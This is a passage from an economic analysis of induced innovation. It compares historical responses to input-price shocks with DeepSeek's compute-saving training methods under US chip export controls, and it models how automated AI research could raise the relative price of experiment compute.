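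The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and targets rented computing capacity. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It could constrain laboratories that train their models abroad more than any earlier control, but it is too recent to have affected any model on the market.

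Trade data suggest only a moderate shock. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compared exports of controlled and uncontrolled products between 2017 and August 2024 and found that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21 percent, about as much as an export tax of 4 to 7 percent would have. But customs categories mix AI chips with ordinary ones, and Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so the shortage at an AI laboratory could have been far worse.

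DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models and many of its methods, provides more direct evidence. Its engineers designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that they installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

### How DeepSeek's methods save compute

An ordinary language model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to process each token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides most layers into many small networks, called experts, and selects a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 256 of these experts in a layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. Processing a token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues estimate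 that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 405B, a model from the American company Meta that uses all its parameters.

Those two models differ in many other ways. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) makes a fairer comparison, between two DeepSeek models trained on the same data. The model with experts performed about as well as the ordinary one while using about 40 percent of the computation. The basic idea of using experts was at least seven years old by then, and DeepSeek improved it by making the experts smaller and more numerous.

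The second method saves memory. To write the next token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones, and it stores two lists of numbers for each of them, called keys and values, so that it need not calculate them again. This store, the cache, grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's version of attention (the part of the model that looks back) stores one much shorter list, c:

c = W₁h,  keys = W₂c,  values = W₃c

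Here h is the layer's representation of the token, and the three W's are learned matrices. Only c and a small component for the token's position go into the cache. In V3 they come to 576 numbers per layer, or 70 kilobytes per token over 61 layers, while Llama 405B needs 516 kilobytes. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this method shrinks the cache by up to 93.3 percent. The method saves memory mostly when the model generates text, and much less in ordinary training.

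DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers need half the memory, and the chip can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But they cover a narrow range, so if a single scale has to fit a very large value, many small values round to zero. The engineers therefore used a separate scale for each group of 128 values, or for each 128-by-128 block of the model's weights. They also added up the results at higher precision, because the H800's own running totals were too imprecise. In tests on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training, but no large open model had used it.

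The last method reduces the time spent waiting for communication. V3's experts are on different servers, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the calculations. If a step needs 10 seconds of each, doing one after the other takes 20 seconds. A schedule called DualPipe brings the total close to 10 seconds by letting the chips calculate with one batch while they send another, but it requires keeping two copies of the parameters. The engineers also restricted each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers, which cuts traffic between servers by up to half.

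| Method | Published | Months since October 2022 | Months since November 2023 | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | January 2024 | 15 | 2 | About 60% of training computation |
| Compressed attention memory | May 2024 | 19 | 6 | Up to 93.3% of the cache |
| 8-bit training | December 2024 | 26 | 13 | Half the memory and up to half the time for the calculations affected |
| Overlapping communication | December 2024 | 26 | 13 | Nearly all the time spent waiting for data |

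*The dates are those of DeepSeek's first publication of each method. The savings overlap and cannot be multiplied together.*

The work must have started well before these dates. The paper on sparse experts appeared too soon after the November 2023 rule to be a response to it.

Only part of this engineering was specific to the restricted chip. The H800's links within a server run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. Splitting a single calculation among several chips requires them to exchange data constantly, so the engineers avoided it during training. Limiting each token to four servers reduces traffic on the network between servers. The H800's slower links did not affect that network, so the limit would have been useful with H100s too, as would sparse experts and 8-bit training.

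*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's engineers have since removed the four-server limit and redesigned how they divide the work among chips. They kept the sparse experts and compressed attention much further. For texts of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in the first DeepSeek model. These look like the inventions Hicks described that would have been profitable even at the old prices, so DeepSeek would have little reason to abandon them if the controls ended.

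### What the $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 includes

DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.788 million chip-hours for training V3: 2.664 million for the main run, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for the final adjustments. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. Many commentators took this figure as proof that a laboratory could build a leading model with very little compute.

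The report states that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, because it counts only chip-hours. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek had run hundreds of experiments before the final run.

In one of these experiments, the engineers tested 8-bit training on a model similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. They trained it on about a trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to the parameters used per token times the number of tokens, so this test took about 4 percent as much computation as V3's main run. The engineers needed a second run of the same size to compare 8-bit with 16-bit training.

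DeepSeek has not published its total spending on experiments. If V3's $5.6 million final run took the same share of compute spending on research and development as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu studied (9.6 to 22.6 percent), DeepSeek's total compute spending on research and development would be $25 million to $58 million.

DeepSeek tried to save compute on experiments. Zhao and colleagues explain that testing every technique on full-size models would have cost too much, so the engineers tested each one extensively on small models, adjusted it briefly at large scale, and then combined everything in a single full run. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much compute this saved, and researchers elsewhere also try ideas on small models first. The other methods save experiment compute indirectly, since a training method that needs less compute also reduces the compute needed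 for test runs. If a run needs only 40 percent of the computation, the same chips can do two and a half times as many runs.

### Did the shortage make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Brookings argues that the chip controls directly led Chinese companies to develop very compute-efficient training methods. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disagrees, because American companies were also constantly making their models more efficient. DeepSeek's own history can't settle the question, because the company dates from 2023, after the first controls, and so has no earlier period for comparison.

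If the controls redirected research, Chinese researchers should have moved toward saving compute more than American ones did. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, using AI papers from 2022 to 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for terms in six areas, including model compression, more efficient training and running models on small devices. For each area, they calculated the difference between the Chinese and American counts in each quarter, then subtracted the difference from the third quarter of 2022, just before the controls. They report that China's relative emphasis on saving compute increased.

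The counts are weak evidence of a change in emphasis, because they are not shares of each country's research. Suppose the Chinese count is 1,000 a quarter and the American count is 800, and both double along with all other AI research. The gap grows from 200 to 400, although neither country has changed its emphasis. Chinese AI research was in fact growing quickly. The counts also include each author of a paper separately, so larger teams raise them. The data cover only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether the gap was already widening. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls and drew researchers everywhere into language models, whose high running costs are a good reason to work on efficiency.

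Jin and colleagues also measured how often developers copied AI software on GitHub around four American policy events. In the weeks after an event, weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. They classed developers only by time of day and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China, so the Chinese group must include many people in Europe and elsewhere. One of the events, the CHIPS and Science Act, was mainly a subsidy law. Copying a project is also closer to diffusion than to invention.

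Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared efficiency more directly. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on a broad knowledge test to its training compute, release period and developer:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

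Here y is the score and C is the training compute. To reach the same score as a given developer, small developers need more compute by a factor of 10 raised to the power of that developer's effect divided by b. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282 and b is 0.789, so small developers need 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3, times as much compute as DeepSeek.

| Developer | Country | Compute efficiency (small developers = 1) |
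|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | China | 7.0 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 |
| Meta | United States | 4.8 |
| Google | United States | 6.2 |
| Anthropic | United States | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | United States | 10 |
| xAI | United States | 13 |
| Microsoft | United States | 60 |
| Nvidia | United States | 61 |

*Calculated from the coefficients of Mertens and colleagues.*

The table shows no general Chinese advantage. DeepSeek ranks last, though its position is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.6 to 8. Microsoft and Nvidia may rank so high partly because of small models trained on the output of larger ones, since the calculation leaves out the larger models' compute.

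DeepSeek does better in a separate regression for the large models of major developers. Its coefficients imply that DeepSeek uses compute about seven times as efficiently as Meta, about as efficiently as Google and a quarter as efficiently as OpenAI. V3's reputation may therefore come partly from comparisons with Meta, which published the details of its large models when most American competitors did not. Outsiders estimated the training compute of the closed American models, so these comparisons are also rough.

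Mertens and colleagues also estimate that progress shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective by late 2024 as in early 2023. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have become much more efficient in these two years without responding to the controls. But they estimate a single effect for each developer over the whole period, so their results cannot show whether Chinese developers improved faster than American ones. They also exclude reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1.

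Much of V3's efficiency came from ideas developed elsewhere. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces V3's training methods to the papers that introduced them. Of the 17 methods it lists, DeepSeek developed only five, and Barnett thinks even five is too high because companies tend to cite their own work.

Barnett also estimated that the original experiments for about half of the 36 methods in the two models could have run on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China. If so, they also put less pressure on researchers to save experiment compute than would be expected from the shortage of chips for large training runs. However, the estimate covers only published experiments and omits failed attempts and many later tests at larger scale. The compute used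 for new methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the same controls could restrict research more over time.

Most of the patent evidence comes from other industries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. A chip company that loses its foreign suppliers has good reason to develop replacements, much as British engineers made Indian cotton easier to use. The study is therefore only weak evidence about whether AI laboratories learned to manage with fewer chips.

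None of these studies shows whether the controls made Chinese AI research more efficient. A better test would track how much compute Chinese and US laboratories need to reach the same score, starting well before October 2022. So far, the evidence best supports a narrower claim, that engineers adapted their training software to the H800's slower links within about two years. Outsiders also cannot estimate a price elasticity, because they don't know how much the shadow price of the laboratories' compute rose.

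### Shortages despite better methods

Chinese laboratories still need more chips despite large gains in efficiency. DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. Efficient methods have not closed this gap, though we don't know how large it would have been without the controls.

Compute has mattered far more than efficiency for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of these models' performance to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold from the top model of their first period to the top model of their last. Shared efficiency gains were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. A laboratory that gets twice as much from each chip as its competitors can make up for having half as many chips, but not for having a tenth as many.

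CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China has enough chips to match the largest single American training runs, though it is at a significant disadvantage overall. A company that puts its chips into one such run has fewer left for experiments and serving users. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports critical shortages at Chinese laboratories, including Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

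In July 2026 Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because demand had outgrown its compute, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. The same month, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) described the company's plans for a significantly larger model and its search for more of Nvidia's advanced chips, so Moonshot was trying hard to get more compute, whatever it was also doing to save it.

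Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company has an interest in keeping its access, and its forecast does not separate the effect of losing compute for experiments from the effect of losing it for training and serving. Still, the forecast suggests that Moonshot does not expect better methods to make up for the loss within one release cycle.

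Barnett cites an estimate that general progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a laboratory that lost half its compute could train a model as good as the one it had planned about seven or eight months later. It would still be behind its competitors, because they would benefit from the same progress.

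## The cases compared: how fast, how large and why

In most of the seven cases, some response appeared within about a year of the shock. The time to the full response varied from two years to several decades, mainly because researchers measured the response at different points between a new idea and its everyday use.

| Shock and its size | What researchers measured | First visible response | Peak or median lag | Size of the response | How long it lasted | Strength of causal evidence |
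|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton famine, 1861: cotton price more than quadrupled by 1863 | British patents for machinery suited to Indian cotton | Same year | Peak after 2 years | 3.1 to 3.5 times the expected rate | Mostly gone by 1867 | Fairly strong, though only three groups of machines were affected |
| Oil shocks, 1973 and 1979: crude oil roughly quadrupled in the first | US energy patents as a share of all patents | Within a year | Median of 3.7 years | Elasticity of 0.354 | Over a decade, gone by 1990 | Strong on direction, weak on size |
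| Household energy prices, 1973 to 1993: electricity up 24%, gas up 69% | Efficiency of appliances in the Sears catalogue | Same year to third year, depending on the appliance | | 27% to 46% of the efficiency gain | | Moderate, and too uncertain for room air conditioners to rule out zero |
| Oil shocks, as above | US energy use per dollar of output | Within a year | Median of over 8 years | Fell by about a third, only partly through innovation | No reversal after 1986 | Weak on innovation's part in the fall |
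| Shale gas boom, from 2009 | Clean patents per existing inventor | Within a year | At least two-thirds of the three-year effect within 2 years | Elasticity of 0.40 | | Moderate, from one event in two neighbouring countries |
| Chinese rare earth limits, 2010: dysprosium price rose 18-fold in 19 months | Patents for saving or replacing rare earths | | Mid-2010s, by grant date | 7.4% more per standard deviation of exposure | Surge over after 2015 | Moderate |
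| US chip controls, from October 2022 | Training methods published by DeepSeek | About 2 years | | | | Weak, with no record from before the controls |

*The median lags for energy patents and energy use come from models. Cells are blank where there is no estimate.*

### Why the sizes cannot be averaged

Unlike Popp's elasticity of 0.354, the cotton figure is a simple ratio of actual to expected patents and doesn't adjust for the size of the price change. The 28 percent for room air conditioners is the share of the total gain due to prices, so it also depends on how much engineers and regulators achieved for other reasons. If those other gains had been half as large, the same 8.2-point price effect would have been 43 percent of the total.

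Equal elasticities can imply different input savings if they measure different things. The elasticity is about 0.35 for both energy patents and the efficiency of room air conditioners, so doubling the energy price would raise each by about 27 percent. An air conditioner that is 27 percent more efficient uses about a fifth less electricity for the same cooling, but a 27 percent rise in patents might save a great deal of energy or none. In Lancashire, for example, patenting tripled while the yarn spun from each pound of Indian cotton rose by 5 to 8 percent.

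The elasticity also depends on which price we use. If we measured the gain in air conditioner efficiency against the price of crude oil, which quadrupled in 1973, instead of the price of electricity, the elasticity would be only 0.06.

Comparing patents with patents is safer. The elasticities are 0.354 for US energy technologies, about 0.34 for green inventions in 18 countries and 0.40 for existing clean-energy inventors. The elasticity for cotton is higher, at roughly 0.8, perhaps because the mills had one obvious substitute with a few well-known faults.

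### Where the time goes

A complete response to a price shock has five parts: people come to believe that the shock will last, researchers move to the problem, researchers invent something, manufacturers redesign their products, and owners replace their equipment. The parts overlap, and most of the studies measured only one or two of them.

The timing of innovation can depend on when companies come to expect higher prices. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021), a review of 227 studies, discusses the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Bel and Joseph found that an oversupply of permits, which repeatedly made the price collapse, reduced patenting of technologies for cutting emissions. Schmidt and colleagues found that companies that saw the market's third phase as a threat spent more on low-carbon research before that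 phase began in 2013. The first two phases had no such effect. Expectations can therefore start a response before the price moves, as they seem to have done among Japanese magnet makers before 2010.

After the shale boom, the movement of researchers was the slowest part of clean energy's response. Existing inventors adjusted quickly, but too few newcomers enter a field each year to change it soon.

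Cotton gins probably took the longest to invent, although part of the delay may be because beliefs about the shortage changed slowly. Honda's magnet without dysprosium or terbium also took time, because the magnet had to be invented and the motor then had to be redesigned. Halving the dysprosium in magnets was much quicker because the method already existed.

For US energy patents, the median lag of 3.7 years includes the time people took to believe the shock mattered, move into the field and invent something. The early jump in solar patents suggests that some inventors took the shock seriously at once. The long tail of the response probably comes from people moving into the field and doing new research, though the data can't separate these from slow changes in expectations.

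Inventors may also have to wait for new science. Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, matched energy patents with the scientific papers they cite. In the most recent decade of their data, the cited papers were on average about 8 years old when inventors applied for a clean-energy patent, up from about 5 in the 1980s. For fossil-fuel patents the figure was about 11 years. These figures measure the age of the science used, not how long a determined inventor would need. Only 2.8 percent of the patents cited any paper that could be traced.

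In a crisis, people mostly use knowledge that already exists. Clancy points out in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* that most of the new clinical trials for covid-19 tested existing drugs, and most of those failed. The vaccines that succeeded drew on decades of basic research. American aircraft makers in the Second World War had far more orders than their workers and machines could fill. Ethan Ilzetzki found that productivity rose most at the makers closest to full capacity. Much of the gain came from production lines, outsourcing and ways of keeping workers, all of which other industries already used.

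A price rise can even delay research by using up the money for it. Grubb and colleagues cite a study of Chinese industries by Ye and colleagues, in which energy-saving patents fell in the year that energy prices rose and increased only later. Ye and colleagues suggest that companies first diverted research money to their energy bills.

Redesign was the main delay for room air conditioners. If the chip controls prompted the adaptation of training software to the H800's slower links, redesign was probably the main delay there too, even though there was no factory to retool.

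Replacing equipment accounts for most of the delay in US energy use's response to prices. Popp's model implies a mean lag of about 4.9 years for patents, redesign takes about 3 years, and replacing 8 percent of the remaining old machines each year has a mean lag of 11.5 years. If each stage begins when the previous one ends, the rough total is 19 years, and replacement makes up almost 60 percent of it. If inventors responded twice as fast, the total would fall by only an eighth. The true total is probably shorter, because firms could buy some efficient machines from the start and inventors often apply for patents while a redesign is under way.

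### What it takes to move a scientist

Companies and governments that want researchers to change direction quickly usually offer money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how much money it takes, using US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also publishes requests for applications, which set money aside for research on a topic it chooses, such as new tools for studying the microbes in the human body.

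Myers used an algorithm to compare the text of each request with each scientist's earlier publications. Two texts score as similar if they often use the same rare terms. Myers then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depends on this similarity, the money available and the expected number of competitors. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health.

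By this estimate, scientists value a topic one standard deviation closer to their past work as much as a fourfold increase in funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier draft, which gives the equivalent funding increase as $1 million a year. Together the two figures imply a starting grant of roughly $330,000 a year.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. In the same species, testing a dengue vaccine would be an unusually close next project, and testing a vaccine for the monkey equivalent of HIV would be an average one. Myers estimates that the scientist would need about four times the funding to be as willing to do the HIV-equivalent project as the dengue one.

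*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a topic raises the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile in similarity. Extra money would therefore mostly attract people already working on similar problems. This fits the clean-energy results, in which people from outside energy showed no clear response to gas prices.

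The fourfold figure may be too high for an ordinary topic. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these requests to fill gaps in the agency's research, and scientists may have left those gaps for good reasons. Pressure from Congress could instead lower the estimate, since its members tend to ask for research on diseases where scientists already see opportunities.

University scientists can also refuse to change topics. Myers's estimate combines the cost of new equipment, which can exceed $100,000 for a single item, with scientists' lack of knowledge and their preference for familiar work. A company can buy the equipment and overrule the preference, but it can't instantly give its staff the knowledge. Even when a grant gets scientists to switch, the change may not last. ACSH reports that many scientists returned to their main interests after the grant ended.

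Scientists who do change topic also tend to produce less influential work. A 2025 study in *Nature* measured how far new papers and patents depart from their authors' earlier research, and found that their impact declines as the distance grows. The study's term for this is the pivot penalty. This penalty is probably related to the reluctance to change topic that Myers measured, since scientists who expect a move to hurt their careers will want more money to make it.

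The anonymous review *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which examined the working-paper version, praises the data but raises several doubts. The rewards of a move may arrive later, in which case part of the penalty is a delay. Journals may have changed their preferences, and broader fields might have been a better basis for the analysis than journals. The reviewer also thinks the study pays too little attention to the benefits of moving. In any case, influence on other researchers is a poor measure of usefulness in a shortage, because an engineer who adapts a known coating to use less dysprosium may save a company millions without being cited.

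### A review of over 200 energy studies

We have only seven cases, and the studies behind them measure different things. Grubb and colleagues reviewed many more studies. Their database search returned 4,798 results, from which they kept the 197 separate studies that met their criteria, and they added about 30 that the search had missed. They concluded that Hicks was right, and that higher energy prices increase patenting in industry, electricity and transport in all but a few cases.

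Their table of price elasticities contains 34 estimates from about 16 studies. The median is 0.39, close to Popp's 0.354, but the estimates range from −0.8 to 2.3.

| Technology | Place and period | Elasticity of patents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 energy technologies | 17 rich countries, 1979–1998 | 0.4 |
| Clean vehicles | 80 countries, 1986–2005 | 0.97 |
| More efficient conventional vehicles | 80 countries, 1986–2005 | 0.28 |
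| Biofuels | 22 rich countries, 1985–2009 | 1.5 |
| Ethanol | United States, 1977–2010 | 0.04 |
| Renewable energy | China, 2006–2016 | 0.78 |
| Solar energy | China, 2006–2013 | −0.8 |

*Selected from the estimates that Grubb and colleagues collected. The prices differ between studies and include those of fuel, oil, electricity and energy in general.*

The two Chinese results are in opposite directions, even though their periods overlap. Results vary so much that the median is a poor prediction for any particular technology.

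The median is probably also too high. Grubb and colleagues list only statistically significant elasticities, so their table leaves out studies that found no clear effect. Adding ten estimates of zero would lower the median to about 0.3. The review also covers only articles in peer-reviewed English-language journals, which may be less likely to publish such studies.

The review's text does report such findings. In nine European countries, energy prices had no significant effect on building-related patents as a whole. Patents for boilers, lighting and air conditioning did respond, with elasticities of 0.7 to 1.15, but those for ventilation and building materials did not. Occupants can replace a boiler or a lamp, but they usually have little control over what the walls are made of. Among more than 5,000 small and medium-sized European firms, energy prices had no significant effect on in-house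 innovation overall, though they mattered more to firms that used a lot of energy and had the technical skills to respond.

Grubb and colleagues also correct one of the earlier comparisons. They report an elasticity of 0.24 for domestic oil costs from the published version of Crabb and Johnson's work on fuel-saving car technology. That figure is much closer to the 0.2 than to the 0.5 that the 2007 draft could imply.

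The review found 27 quantitative studies of how energy and carbon prices affect patents, but only three, including the Sears study, of how they affect the cost or performance of technology. Carbon prices and similar measures mostly led companies to make small improvements to what they already had, with little sign of more radical invention.

Ian Sue Wing's study of 35 American industries from 1958 to 2000 gives some idea of the eventual effect. Before the oil shocks, new technology tended to increase energy use, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with prices. From 1980 it saved energy, and by 2000 price-induced technology accounted for about 40 percent of the fall in energy intensity due to technical change.

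Some of the savings also outlasted the high prices. Adeyemi and Hunt followed industrial energy demand in 15 rich countries over 49 years. When prices reached new highs, a 1 percent rise lowered demand by 0.06 to 1.22 percent in the long run, depending on the country. When prices fell by 1 percent, demand rose by 0.18 percent at most. Induced innovation would produce this pattern, because inventions remain available after prices fall. But the same pattern would appear if firms bought efficient machines while energy was expensive and then kept them, even if energy prices had not influenced the machines' design.

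### Farm studies that found little

The most discouraging results come from American agriculture. Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan argued that successful economies develop technology to save whatever is scarce, and early tests gave this considerable support. Olmstead and Rhode (1993), in *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture*, examined new state and regional data for 1880 to 1980 and could not confirm their argument. Liu and Shumway (2009), in *Induced Innovation in U.S. Agriculture*, applied three very different methods to state data and found little support with any of them.

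Liu and Shumway suggest that the hypothesis could still be true, because their tests, like most earlier ones, cover the demand for input-saving technology but not the cost of creating it. Suppose land becomes 20 percent more expensive relative to labour, but a machine that saves labour costs half as much to develop as a seed that saves land. Companies may sensibly develop the machine, and a test based only on input prices would then count against the hypothesis.

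Accounting for the cost of invention slightly strengthens the evidence that innovation responds to input prices. *Testing the Induced Innovation Hypothesis*, which considers both the demand for inventions and the cost of producing them for land, labour, fertiliser and energy, reports "non-trivial but limited support". Popp's energy results were also sensitive to how the model measured useful knowledge.

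Another farm study, Thirtle, Schimmelpfennig and Townsend's *Induced Innovation in United States Agriculture, 1880–1990* (2002), is more favourable to induced innovation. It separated the use of known methods from technological change, and found that changes in relative prices and research spending came before changes in which inputs the new technology saved. Induced innovation would produce that order, although something else could have driven both sets of changes.

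The farm studies cover a century of mostly gradual change, in which the effect of prices is harder to detect than after an embargo. They are still evidence against the idea that prices reliably influence research. If the effect were strong everywhere, economists should not have needed such careful modelling to find it in one of the best-documented industries.

### Are shocks famous because inventors responded?

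Historians seldom write about shortages that inventors ignored, so the well-known cases can overstate the average effect. If patenting triples after half of all large shocks and stays the same after the other half, it doubles on average, but anyone who studies only the memorable cases will report a tripling. Clancy acknowledges choosing crises that make compelling, simple charts, and notes that the best-known one is less tidy than it looks. Much of the benefit from the energy research that followed the oil shocks came after prices had fallen.

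Selection can also happen within a case. Solar energy is the usual example of how innovation responded to the oil shocks, but patents for continuous casting fell over the same years. Hanlon and Popp guard against this by reporting whole sets of technologies, including some that did not respond.

The choice of famous shocks probably does not explain why energy studies find that innovation responds to prices. Ley and colleagues used ordinary differences in energy prices between industries and found an elasticity close to Popp's. Grubb and colleagues cite work by Hoppmann and colleagues showing that a less famous price rise, in silicon, turned solar researchers toward thin-film cells. Journals' preference for clear results may still make the response look larger than it is.

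The case of the chip controls is more exposed to this problem. People began asking whether the controls had made Chinese laboratories more efficient largely because DeepSeek-V3 was so good. A laboratory that ran short of chips and found no way to compensate would have published much less to study.

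## How quickly AI research could turn to saving experiment compute

Cotton, oil and rare earths became expensive because less of them reached buyers. Experiment compute could become expensive even while its supply grows, because a laboratory with abundant AI labour would have more ideas to test on its chips. The Decoder reports that in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for automated research, compute is the only remaining limit on the pace of progress.

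### Abundant labour and the price of an experiment

Economists usually describe such a laboratory with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The shadow price of compute relative to that of labour is

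γ/(1 − γ) × (L/K)^(1/σ)

It rises whenever labour grows faster than compute, and more steeply when the two are hard to substitute for each other. The table shows the effect of a tenfold increase in labour with no extra compute, starting from equal amounts of each and with γ at 0.5.

| σ | Research effort | Value of a chip-hour | Value of a chip-hour relative to an hour of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
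| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 3.4 times | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.5 times | 27 times |

*Calculated from the formula. Value means the extra research effort that one more unit would bring.*

At a σ of 0.7, a chip-hour becomes only 3.5 times as valuable, but its price relative to labour rises 27-fold, mainly because an extra hour of labour becomes worth much less. This difference hardly mattered in the energy studies, since the price of oil changed far more than wages did. For AI research, a modeller has to decide whether researchers respond to the value of a chip-hour itself or to its price relative to labour.

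AI labour also runs on chips. If managers can move chips freely between AI researchers and experiments, the laboratory gives up the research labour that each chip-hour of experiments could have supplied. The relative price of compute therefore rises tenfold when a chip-hour yields ten times as much research labour, whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ. The laboratory then shifts chips toward AI researchers if σ is above one and toward experiments if it is below one.

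### Two estimates from the same data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI laboratories in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. That assumption gives an equation they could estimate:

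ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of employees, w is their average wage and r is the price of compute. σ is 2.58 if laboratories use 2.58 percent more compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

In a second version, the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which Whitfill and Wu calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. If a laboratory's largest model takes ten times as much compute to train, the laboratory needs ten times as much research compute to run the same number of these experiments.

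| | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

*Estimates of σ by Whitfill and Wu, with standard errors in brackets.*

The first column mostly suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes, and the second that they are hardly substitutes at all. The model doesn't allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In both versions, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that it is a substitute for labour if its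 price was falling and a complement if its price was rising.

Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the 0.89 in the first column is below one, while the main estimate is above it. The second column has a more serious weakness. Figures for research compute are so scarce that they set it at one-third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant and cancels research compute out of the second equation, so the estimate reflects only how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls the findings inconclusive.

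### Epoch AI and Davidson on the ceiling

If σ is below one, extra labour alone can speed up research only to a ceiling. When γ is 0.5, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the original speed, or about five times if σ is 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that the ceiling could be low. They used an elasticity of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that a speed-up from software alone would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

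Tom Davidson quotes and disputes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that estimates such as the one for manufacturing come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover changes in the number of workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. That is already slightly above the manufacturing ceiling.

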